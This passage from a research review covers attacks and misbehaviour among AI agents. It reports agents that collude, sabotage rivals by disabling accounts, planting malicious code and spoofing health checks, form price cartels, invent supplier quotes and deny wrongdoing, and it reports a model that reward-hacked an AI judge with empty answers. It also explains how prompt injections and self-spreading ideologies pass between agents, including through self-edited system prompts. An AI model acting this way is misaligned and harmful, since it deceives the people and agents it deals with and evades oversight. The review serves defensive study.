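| Contradicting agents | 10 | 23 | 14 |
| Colluding agents | 4 | 13 | 3 |

The low rates for collusion don't mean that the teams resisted it. Refusals were almost entirely absent, and most runs ended with the agents trying to carry out the harmful task and failing. Often one colluding agent did its part and the other didn't. More capable agents might make fewer such mistakes. (The paper gives the range for collusion as 2-16%, but its detailed results run from 0% to 34%.)

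Indirect injection succeeded half as often when a team had a central agent as when agents took fixed turns, perhaps because misleading text had to pass through the central agent before affecting the others. Kavathekar and colleagues warn that a central agent also creates a single point of failure. In one run, an agent noted that a request to delete every quiz record might be malicious, but then deleted the records.

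Most of the models were from 2023 to early 2025. In several attacks, including the Byzantine and colluding ones, the researchers also gave the agents tools made for the harmful task, which a real attacker would have to find or install. The comparison between types of attack is probably more informative than the rates.

### How far an altered objective travels

If an injected prompt tells an agent to pass it on, it may reach agents that the attacker can't contact. In 2024, Lee and Tiwari studied self-replicating prompt injections between language models, and Cohen and colleagues introduced a worm that spread malicious prompts from one user's assistant to others, for instance by email. Some of these attacks rely on a shared memory that stores incoming text word for word, so the software copies the prompt.

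*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could spread an objective by persuading others to adopt it. The researchers put six agents on a shared coding project. One agent's system prompt gave it an ideology and instructions to spread it, and that agent could only send messages. A language model produced variants of the prompt, and the researchers kept the ones that spread best. They counted an agent as infected only if its own notes clearly advocated the ideology at the end.

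Harmless ideologies, such as concern for whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Infected Gemini agents abandoned their coding tasks and wrote scripts to keep the ideology in place. In one of 20 trials, they also probed the network. When the first agent could contact only one other agent, the ideology seldom reached the rest.

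A second experiment tested longer chains. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages, and then lost all memory of the session except what they had saved in files. The software added the contents of one of these files to the agent's system prompt at the start of each session, so an agent that saved something there was rewriting its own standing instructions.

When the idea told agents to take some action, such as running an install script, 88% of the infected agents saved it in the special file. They infected the next agent 55% of the time. The other 12% saved it elsewhere and succeeded only 17% of the time, mostly because they failed to bring it up again. The overall rate was

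0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 = 0.50

If every infected agent met three uninfected ones and infected half of them, each generation would be 1.5 times the size of the last, and the tenth would contain about 58 agents for each original one. At a 17% infection rate, three meetings would produce only 0.51 new infections, and the idea would die out. An agent that can't edit its own system prompt is therefore much less useful for spreading one.

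An attacker's message may lose its intended meaning as it spreads between agents. After passing through several agents, an ideology of American dominance became a remark about depending on Linux and a common type of processor, yet it kept spreading just as well. The harmful versions that survived kept their content because they included an instruction for each agent to copy the text exactly.

Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". Adding a paragraph to agents' instructions that warned about ideas that spread themselves made the agents almost totally immune, even when the researchers bred new versions to overcome the warning. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to clean up their files. Agents with work to do were less susceptible than idle ones, and agents that believed they were on social media trusted messages less. In a simulated social network, the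 researchers got an idea to spread only with help from a script that overwrote the special file directly.

Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, accepts that these risks are currently easy to mitigate but suggests that this result may partly reflect the difficulty of simulating realistic spread. The ideas in the experiment came from an artificial breeding process. Ideas that arise among agents working together may fit what the agents are already inclined to do, as in the Hugging Face incident, where some agents cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue an attack.

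A warning also helps only if the agent can recognise what it was warned about. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied "subliminal prompting", in which text with no apparent connection to a concept makes a model favour that concept. They gave such text to one agent in a network of six. The bias weakened as it passed between agents but persisted throughout the network in both layouts they tried. Anderson thinks this kind of spread would be much harder to filter or monitor. But because the bias weakens as it spreads, it may matter less in long chains than an instruction that agents copy word for word.

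Agents can also pass an objective to their successors. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 20 scenarios in which an agent with a harmful goal wrote notes that later agents inherited. Every leading model tested could pass the goal on, and it could survive 100 unrelated sessions. An auditing model reduced the transmission rate from 71% to 34%. Removing the memory still left it at 11%, because the agents put the goal in ordinary files instead. When agents started with only a set of values and no instruction to spread them, they still passed on misaligned goals in 18% of runs. Papadopoulos and colleagues' warning was about self-spreading ideas, so it might not work against notes that look like a colleague's ordinary working notes.

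### Containing the damage

One of the two main views on how to handle injection is that a model reading instructions and data in one stream will never separate them reliably, so operators can only limit what a deceived agent can do. In support of this view, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that attacks adapted to particular defences could bypass them. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found no single kind of defence that was robust, efficient, scalable and broad in coverage. It lists self-spreading prompts among the attacks that existing defences cover least.

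Claude fell for none of the injection attacks in the AgentLAB tests, which is the best evidence to suggest that models can learn to ignore instructions from the wrong source. But a model that ignores such instructions still has to decide which claims to believe, and the same model fell for 38.8% of the memory attacks, in which the false text looked like information about the user.

The second view is that a well-designed system can limit the damage even if an attacker misleads the model. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) takes this approach and assumes that anything the agent reads may compromise the model. The software records where the agent got each detail of an action, such as an email's recipient address. It compares the action with those in earlier legitimate runs and checks whether sensitive details came from a trusted source. If these checks are inconclusive, another language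 model compares the action with the user's request. The system blocked 94.3% of injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs.

The remaining 5.7% matters if attackers can keep trying. Suppose 20% of injections succeed against an unprotected agent. With this defence, 0.2 × 0.057 = 1.14% would succeed. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts would still have a 68% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.9886¹⁰⁰ = 0.68. The defence would also interrupt about 49 of every 1,000 legitimate runs.

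Stricter designs try to keep untrusted text from influencing the plan at all. CaMeL works out the permitted steps from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything else. FIDES labels each piece of information by how much the system can trust it and enforces rules about where it may go. Sequeira and Iqbal, whose own system competes with CaMeL, report that CaMeL completed none of the tasks in a test of open-ended work. Any design that fixes the plan in advance has trouble with such work, because an agent asked to "deal with whatever is in this email" can't plan everything before it has read the email.

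These designs control actions, so they don't stop an injection that only distorts what the agent tells its user. They are also poorly suited to stopping objective drifting, because an agent that buys the $49.99 shirt uses the same shop, tools and kind of product listing as one that buys the $13.71 shirt. Agent-Sentry's final check might flag the price, but that check is itself a language model reading text. For a request as simple as "the cheapest one that fits", an ordinary program could sort the listings by price and ignore the descriptions. That wouldn't work for a user who wants a kettle that will last, because the evidence about durability is in the text that sellers and reviewers write.

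## 2025-2026: sellers, authors and contestants who target an AI that chooses

A product page can influence an agent without containing any instructions. Suppose a shopper asks an agent for a good kettle, and the agent reads every listing accurately, then buys the one it rates highest. If the agent's rating also depends on something unrelated to the kettle's quality, such as the listing's place on the page, sellers can compete for that place instead of making better kettles. This irrelevant part of the metric corresponds to X in the model of optimisation theft.

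Researchers have to estimate the criteria a language model uses to choose a product, such as a kettle, because nobody has written them down. They do this by changing the listings and recording what the agent buys.

### What a shopping agent rewards

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as staplers, in two rows of four. The researchers shuffled the positions and varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also attached tags at random: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the shop's own endorsement) or a warning that only a few were left. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made nearly 4,000 choices for a shopper whose only requirement was that the product be good.

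From these choices the researchers estimated a score, U, for each product, which corresponds to M. The chance that an agent buys product j is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

where the sum covers all eight products. The score includes a term −c × ln(price), so a seller who gains b points from something else can multiply his price by exp(b/c) without losing sales. For Claude, the top row was worth 1.224 points and c was 1.623, which gives a factor of exp(1.224 / 1.623) = 2.13. The table shows how much more a seller could charge, in per cent, after each of four changes:

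| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113 | 91 | 17 |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 92 | 65 | 138 |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 35 | 67 | 28 |
| Twice as many reviews | 19 | 37 | 17 |

The row was random in this experiment, so its whole effect was X. In a real shop, the top results may be there because they sell well, so an agent that favours them may be using real evidence. But the shop decides the order, so it can sell the top row to whoever pays most and gain from the agent's habit whichever seller wins.

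Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when they received a plain list of products instead of a picture of the page. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the bottom row in a preview version and the top row in the official release. In a December 2025 revision of their paper, Allouah and colleagues still found strong position biases, which varied between providers and between versions of a model.

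### Advertising with and without a label

The "Sponsored" tag made agents less likely to buy a product. It lowered a 10% chance of selection to 8.9% with Claude, 8.0% with GPT-4.1 and 7.9% with Gemini. Sellers normally buy an advertisement to get a better position, which raises the chance of selection by more than the tag lowers it. If the two effects simply add up, a labelled advertisement that moved the product from the bottom row to the top would raise its chance from 10% to about 25% with Claude and 20% with GPT-4.1, but only to 11% with Gemini.

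A seller can avoid the label by rewriting his own listing. Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI agent one product's details and its rivals' market shares, and asked it to rewrite the description without inventing features. They compared 200 purchases before the change with 200 after it. On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. A quarter of the rewrites had a statistically significant effect, and the largest gain was 23.6 points, for a phone cover.

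Some of that gain may have been good for the shopper. If a kettle switches itself off when empty, a new description that adds this fact gives the agent a better reason to buy it. One way to separate advertising from manipulation is to ask whether the shopper would still want something to influence her agent if she knew about it. She would probably say yes to the safety feature. She might accept a labelled advertisement too, because her agent can discount it.

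The buyer would have less reason to accept a choice swayed by wording alone. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much of a price increase such wording can offset. They showed agents two matched products, either headphones or coffee machines, and added one sentence to one of them. Then they raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. In one test, one listing said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product, and the other said that 1 out of 10 returns it. The two sentences give the same information, so any preference between them is a response to the wording.

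This framing had one of the largest price premiums in the audit, although at equal prices agents chose a product with this framing less often than one with a low-stock warning. Six other comparisons show why frequency of choice is a poor measure of a sentence's effect. At equal prices, agents chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time in all six, so the sentences looked equally powerful. But the price premium that cancelled the sentence's effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 pair of headphones.

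Shoppers can lose money here, whereas the victim loses nothing in the mildest form of optimisation theft. Two identical products at the same price would each sell half the time. A seller who uses the strongest sentence can charge 21.4% more and still sell half the time, and his buyers pay the difference. The full set of sentences was tested only on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so these figures may not apply to newer models.

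### Claims that nobody checks

Sellers can also invent claims, which is input spoofing even if the claim appears in the same product description as honest marketing. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, tested this with sets of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands. When the ratings, prices and ingredients were identical, three models chose the real brand in all 670 trials. An unknown brand needed a rating only about 0.075 stars higher to win half of its contests against the real one.

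Chu and Hou then left the ratings equal and added persuasive text to the unknown brand's description. An appeal to authority, such as an invented clinical trial with a sample size and a significance level, raised the brand's success rate from about 4% to 73%. That was equivalent to an extra 0.17 stars or a 15.3% discount. Claims of scarcity raised it only to 11.6%. Unlike a low-stock warning, which gives no information about a cream's quality, a clinical trial would be excellent evidence if it existed.

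The advantage shrank as more of the invented brands made such claims. The table's last column divides the real brand's lost sales equally among the brands making claims, because brands without claims got no recommendations.

| Unknown brands making claims | Real brand's share (%) | Average share of each brand making claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | – |
| 1 | 19.8 | 80.2 |
| 3 | 55.0 | 15.0 |
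| 6 | 75.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 93.8 | 0.7 |

Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, and it resembles one in that an unknown brand does better by making the claim, whatever its rivals do. But in a prisoner's dilemma everyone ends up worse off than if nobody had done it, and here the unknown brands go from nothing to 0.7% each. The pattern is closer to the futile faking in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, where anyone who abstains falls behind. The shopper is worse off than the shares suggest, because it can no longer tell a brand that has run a real trial from eight that haven't.

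To stop sellers from manipulating rankings, a platform has to find the manipulated listings. *SCI-Defense* (2026) examines texts that promote a seller's own item, one of which moved a hose from tenth place to first. It reports that items with optimised texts reached the top three in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without them. Rewriting every listing before the ranking model reads it weakens these attacks, but it also changes honest listings and doesn't show which sellers cheated.

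Detection looks easier in Nimase, Chen and colleagues' *GEO-Bench* (2026), which compares 15 ways of raising a product's rank. A language model judge could tell every effective method from clean text. Real platforms have a harder task because honest sellers also edit their descriptions to sell more. Nimase and colleagues also found that changing only the evaluation script could change the measured gains five-fold, so percentages from different experiments aren't directly comparable.

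Their most useful finding for a defender is that attackers who didn't know the ranking prompt did best by querying the live system repeatedly and keeping what worked. Text optimised on a model's internal weights did worst.

### A market with agents on both sides

In these experiments the seller writes a page and waits. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which the sellers have agents too. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, gave each customer an assistant agent that searches for businesses, asks them questions and pays for one of their offers. The businesses were Mexican restaurants or building contractors, with 33 customers and 99 businesses in the small version and 100 and 300 in the medium one. A customer's payoff was

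utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The value was twice the average price of the items. If dinner costs $20 on average, a complete dinner for $18 is worth 40 − 18 = $22 to the customer, and one without the parking space she asked for is worth −$18.

Some businesses then cheated in their descriptions. They invented awards, made up satisfied customers or spread scares about food poisoning at rival restaurants, and two other versions of the descriptions contained injected instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though Gemini sent an average of 1.6 out of 3 payments to restaurants that used the stronger injection. With weaker models, including GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-4B, injected instructions often diverted every payment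 to the cheating business.

Businesses could win more easily by replying first than by making false claims. Assistants accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model most resistant to false claims, took the first offer every time in some conditions. The customer wants a complete order at a low price, but accepting the first offer rewards speed, so the business with the fastest software gains. Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the first offer over later ones in all models. In their own data, however, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time when hiring contractors, a 4.5-fold advantage.

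Accepting the first offer saves a customer time and does no harm if the other offers are equally good, but she loses money if a better one would have followed. If the first restaurant asks $24 for the $20 dinner and another would have asked $18, she loses $6. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this happened in their larger searches. When assistants saw 100 search results instead of 3, total customer utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. An assistant that talks to more unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor offer early and accept it.

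The incentive for businesses to make offers quickly is unusually easy to remove. The marketplace could hold all offers until a deadline and deliver them together in random order, and the assistant wouldn't need to change.

### Are stronger models harder to capture?

Newer models are better at simple comparisons. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o failed to choose a product rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical rivals 71.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1 failed about 16% of the time. A seller with a slightly better product therefore has less need to compete on anything else. The experiments with restaurants also suggest that stronger models are better at ignoring crude tricks.

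Invented evidence is different. Gemini 3 Flash, the newest model that Chu and Hou name with its version, was also the most credulous. This is how often an unknown brand beat the real one, in per cent, as the claims of authority became stronger:

| Model | Subtle | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 14 | 55 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 69 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 99 | 100 |

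Claude apparently became suspicious when the claims were extravagant, but a seller who knew this would use the moderate version. Even a more capable model cannot tell from the listing alone whether a plausible trial took place. It would have to look the trial up, and shopping agents may not do so. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found, in separate shopping experiments, that most agents preferred to decide quickly rather than gather more information.

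Even a more capable agent also has to choose between equally good options, and sellers can learn whatever it uses to break the tie. Choosing at random would be safe if the options really were equal. Buecheler and colleagues tested one model, Jev, that returns a probability for each choice instead of writing text. It resisted most of their added sentences but still responded to the strongest claims of popularity, so the weakness isn't limited to models that write their answers.

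OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to the models in these experiments, so the rates could be much lower now, especially for injected instructions. The findings on position bias are a little more likely to still hold, since the bias has already persisted through several changes of model.

### Judges that reward an empty answer

Developers also use language models to choose between answers, because comparing thousands of them by hand is slow. A "judge" model picks the better of two answers or marks each one as right or wrong. The developer's goal is a model that answers well, and the metric is the judge's verdict.

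*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested how far a model's score can diverge from the quality of its answers by submitting a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant response to every question. It achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses an LLM as the judge, even though the benchmark corrects for the length of answers. A company could gain publicity from such a score, though it would have to disguise the trick.

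Even shorter responses can fool judges that mark answers as right or wrong. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted responses that were only punctuation, such as a colon, up to 35% of the time. Phrases that introduce reasoning without giving any, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", can also pass as correct answers.

These errors matter most when the verdict is a reward in training. Suppose a model can solve 30% of its practice problems, and the judge accepts every right answer but also accepts a colon 35% of the time. Honest attempts earn 0.30 per problem on average, while colons earn 0.35. The model would do better still by solving what it can and writing a colon for the rest:

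0.30 + 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.545

Training may not find that mixture, and a model that settles for producing only colons stops practising the task. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on judges, describes a similar case in which a model discovered the trick by itself during training and ended up producing almost nothing except opening phrases. No outsider gained from this. The developer owned both the judge and the model, and the incentive it had set up backfired.

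Judges trained to recognise these responses accepted them almost 0% of the time. They improved on GPT-4o, but the test used the kind of trick the training was meant to stop. KataGo's developers also almost eliminated one attack, but retrained adversaries then found others.

### Notes to the reviewer in white space

Academic authors have tried to influence AI judges too. In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions in manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv, in text that a language model would read but a human wouldn't notice. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 such manuscripts. Some of the hidden instructions told the AI to write a positive review, and others gave it a detailed framework for evaluating the paper.

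An editor aims to publish sound work and uses reviewers' recommendations as the metric. If a reviewer passes the manuscript to a language model, the hidden text can raise the recommendation without improving the paper, which benefits the authors. This is prompt injection rather than optimisation theft because the text contains instructions for the model. An author who learned which phrases AI reviewers rate highly and used them openly would be closer to the seller with the reworded listing.

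The 2025 analysis rejects the defence that the text was a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI, because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. A trap would work just as well if it asked for an unusual word in the review, which an editor could search for and which wouldn't help the paper. The analysis allows that some authors may have copied the text naively.

Elsevier prohibits AI in peer review, while Springer Nature permits limited use if the reviewer discloses it. A ban works only if reviewers obey it, and a reviewer who secretly uses AI is also unlikely to report a suspicious manuscript. Under either policy, checking files for invisible text would catch the simple cases, but journals have to do this at submission because authors can remove the text before publication.

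### Ten tries at a leaderboard

People choosing a language model often consult Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site calculates each model's score from these votes. People using the leaderboard want the most useful model and rely on the score to find it, so contestants can exploit the score even though the judges are human.

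*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of preferred companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period the paper covers. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the leaderboard's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

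Whether this misleads anyone depends on why the ten scores differ. If the scores are normally distributed, a 100-point gain from picking the best of ten implies a standard deviation of about 65 points. If the versions differ that much in quality, the company has found a better model and its users benefit. If the versions are identical and their scores differ only by luck in the voting, all 100 points are error, as in the optimiser's curse. If each source contributes half the variance, the expected improvement in quality is 50 points.

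In tests on the real site, submitting several versions helped even when the models were identical or nearly identical, so luck accounts for at least some of the gain. The company filters the evidence, as the kettle seller does with his refunds. The site could remove the effect of luck by scoring each model only on votes cast after its release. Publishing every private score would also help, because readers could then allow for the number of attempts.

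False votes are a more direct method, and they count as spoofing. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated them under the idealised assumption that the attacker always knew which models he was voting on. With 20,000 extra votes, an attacker who voted only when his own model appeared raised it by 4 places on average. One who also voted in contests between other models raised it by about 10. Scores are relative, so a vote against a close rival helps even when the attacker's own model isn't in the contest.

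The simulation gives an upper limit, and the models it promoted, such as Llama-2-13B, were already old in 2025. If a site checked only the votes for the model that had risen, it would miss most of the second attacker's votes.

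## 2026: agents that deceive and obstruct each other without being told to

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that attacked one another when nobody had asked them to. In most experiments on teams of agents, by contrast, researchers set one agent against the others, and sellers, authors and companies invented most of the tricks that worked on shopping agents, AI reviewers and leaderboards. Anthropic's experiments used several of its own Claude models, from Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to the more capable Mythos 5.

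### Three languages for one backend

In one experiment, Anthropic had three copies of the same model work on a single Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. It told each copy to move the backend to a different language (it mentions Rust, Go and TypeScript) and didn't tell any copy about the other two. It ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

The agents' goals were incompatible, so each kept finding its work undone. All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work.

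One Opus 4.6 agent, working in Rust, planned a subtler attack on the TypeScript agent, which had set up a "watchdog" script to keep checking whether the right backend was running. The Rust agent decided to make its own backend report "typescript" in its health check, a status message that a program gives on request, so that the watchdog would identify it as the TypeScript version.

This is input spoofing, because the victim's goal is a working TypeScript backend but its metric is a word in a status message that the opponent controls. A watchdog that examined the program itself would be harder to fool, but at least some agents had full administrator rights on the shared machine, which would let them tamper with almost anything a rival examined. The plan comes from the agent's written reasoning, which is good evidence of what the agent intended but not of how often such tricks succeed.

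Locking a rival's account stops the rival from acting but doesn't mislead it, so under Manheim's definition it is closer to stealing a buyer's kettle than to misleading the buyer with fake reviews. The disguised code could also make the victim retaliate against the wrong agent.

The models differed most in how the conflict ended. With Mythos 5, all three agents agreed to a truce in 98% of episodes (about 118 of 120). Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, with one agent locking the others out, or hadn't ended after four hours. In some episodes, all but one of the agents gave up. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

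Agents that made peace often left written apologies, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a program it had hidden.

Some runs with the Mythos models ended in a truce only after one agent had won by force, then reversed what it had done and negotiated. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at cooperating, and can take forceful action sooner.

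The 98% figure also comes from agents that were all copies of one model. A Mythos 5 agent that offers a truce to another Mythos 5 agent has a rival inclined to accept, whereas Opus 4.6 might use the same offer as a chance to lock the first agent out. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, so such conflicts aren't purely artificial. But the experiment can't show how common they are, because it gives every agent contradictory orders.

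### Choosing the contest

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter by comparing how well the application performed in each language, and the losers accepted the result. Beforehand, the agent working in Rust had expected Rust to win, described its proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled", and looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. One reasoning trace included a warning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

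Suppose the Rust version answers requests fastest, the Go version takes the least time to build, and most of the company's programmers already know TypeScript. Each language wins on one criterion, so the choice of criterion determines the winner. Here the opponent influences the metric and leaves the options as they are, whereas in optimisation theft it knows the metric and rearranges the options. If the Rust agent gets response speed chosen as the criterion, the other agents can measure everything honestly and still end up serving its goal.

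The three agents could make the contest fairer by each naming a criterion and drawing lots, which would give each language one chance in three. That would protect the agents from one another, but it wouldn't protect the company. If the company needs a backend that its staff can maintain, a fair lottery will still pick the wrong language two times out of three. The contest did far less damage than the malware, but it also led two agents to abandon their instructions under an agreement that no human had approved.

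### Listening to a liar

Anthropic tested whether a listener agent could find out which other agents were lying. The listener had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts, each with partial and overlapping knowledge of that world, sent it reports. One scout gave false reports at a fixed rate on matters that affected the decision. Anthropic never told the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

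It compared the listeners with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" permanently ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. Suppose traffic moves at 40 km/h on route A and 50 km/h on route B. Two honest scouts report 40 for route A, and the liar reports 85. The average is 55, so the first policy takes route A, which is slower. The second ignores the liar, which leaves an estimate of 40, and takes route B.

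As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing between two routes. In general, newer models closed more of the gap between trusting everyone and identifying the liar perfectly.

These results probably overstate how well a listener would do against a real opponent. A scripted liar gives itself away by lying at the same rate throughout. An opponent that could choose when to lie would lie only about roads that no other scout had seen, or tell the truth about nine low-stakes decisions and lie about a high-stakes tenth. If it controlled two of the four scouts, it could also have both contradict an honest one, and the second policy would then drop the honest scout.

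A listener can also be too suspicious. In another test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. Suppose all four know the same three points in favour of Ann, and each also knows a different point in favour of Ben. Ben has four points in total to Ann's three, but each agent starts out knowing three for Ann and only one for Ben. The group chooses correctly only if each agent shares the point it alone knows and the others believe it.

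A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups of the other models in only 17% to 36%. The other models' groups did worse than a coin toss because the evidence the agents shared favored the wrong choice. An opponent who understood this could exploit it without lying, by sending Ann's true strengths to all four agents and leaving Ben's scattered.

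Anthropic warns that making agents uniformly more trusting or more sceptical would improve results on one test and worsen them on the other. But Mythos 5 did best on both, so a model can get better at judging when to trust.

### Crowding and collusion

Agents can also obstruct one another without deception. Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job. This behavior resembles Manheim's model of contention, in which agents waste resources competing for a fixed supply.

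Using copies of one model makes this worse, because the copies tend to make the same choices at the same time. When 30 agents started work on a game together, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

A shared forum where agents can agree on rules might prevent the crowding, but it can also help them make agreements that hurt everyone else. In a pricing experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, which each bought for 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

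If four sellers split 100 customers equally at a price of 14, each makes a profit of 4 on 25 sales, or 100 in total. A seller that cuts its price to 13 and attracts all the customers makes 3 on each of 100 sales, or 300. The temptation to undercut keeps prices down for customers, and an agreement between the sellers removes it.

After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching alone doesn't prove it, because identical sellers in an all-out price war would also end up charging the same price, close to 10. The test for collusion is how far above 10 the matched price stays.

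### Vending machines and the cost of honesty

Sellers can also exploit one another through a price agreement. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email each other. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. A rival that kept to the minimum would have lost customers to GPT-5.6 Sol.

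The test was Vending-Bench Arena, a version of the AI testing company Andon Labs' Vending-Bench simulation in which several models compete at the same location. Each model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine business for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel, sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. The supplier advice is another case of input spoofing, since the competitors wanted low costs and could rely only on what the agent told them.

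The agents' instructions put them under pressure, though nobody told them to lie. *Andon Labs*, an online summary of the company's work for Anthropic, reports that the Arena prompt in the tests of Mythos Preview told agents they were competing and threatened to shut down the less profitable ones. This is close to a cobra effect, because agents are rewarded for their final balance however they obtain it.

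Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the previous model, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in withstanding hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misbehaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 then fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals than Opus 4.7.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.8 also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 had negotiated.

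Most of the deception disappeared when Anthropic removed the training. Andon Labs found no false promises of refunds or attempts to control a competitor's supplies. But Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, so Anderson is not right that the cartels disappeared too. In one run, it reached an agreement with two competitors and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened to start a price war with agents that undercut the agreed price.

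The cost of removing the training is hard to measure, because Opus 4.8 did much better when it reasoned less. These are the final balances at two effort settings:

| Effort setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | $7,945 |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | $2,184 |

Andon Labs suspects that at the higher setting Opus 4.8 filled its working memory with reasoning and had to condense it more often, so it forgot more. If so, much of the $7,945 is unrelated to honesty or scams. The two models also differ in other ways, and Anthropic removed the business training and the training against hostile agents together, so we can't tell which training encouraged the lying.

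An agent can do well in the Arena without lying. GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 while quoting real prices to suppliers and refunding its customers, although it took part in price cartels. So resistance to exploitation can coexist with honesty towards suppliers and customers, even if Anthropic's training for one weakened the other.

Later models have mostly gone back to deceiving suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 invented a cheaper quote from another distributor and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) notes that Opus 5 also made up supplier bids.

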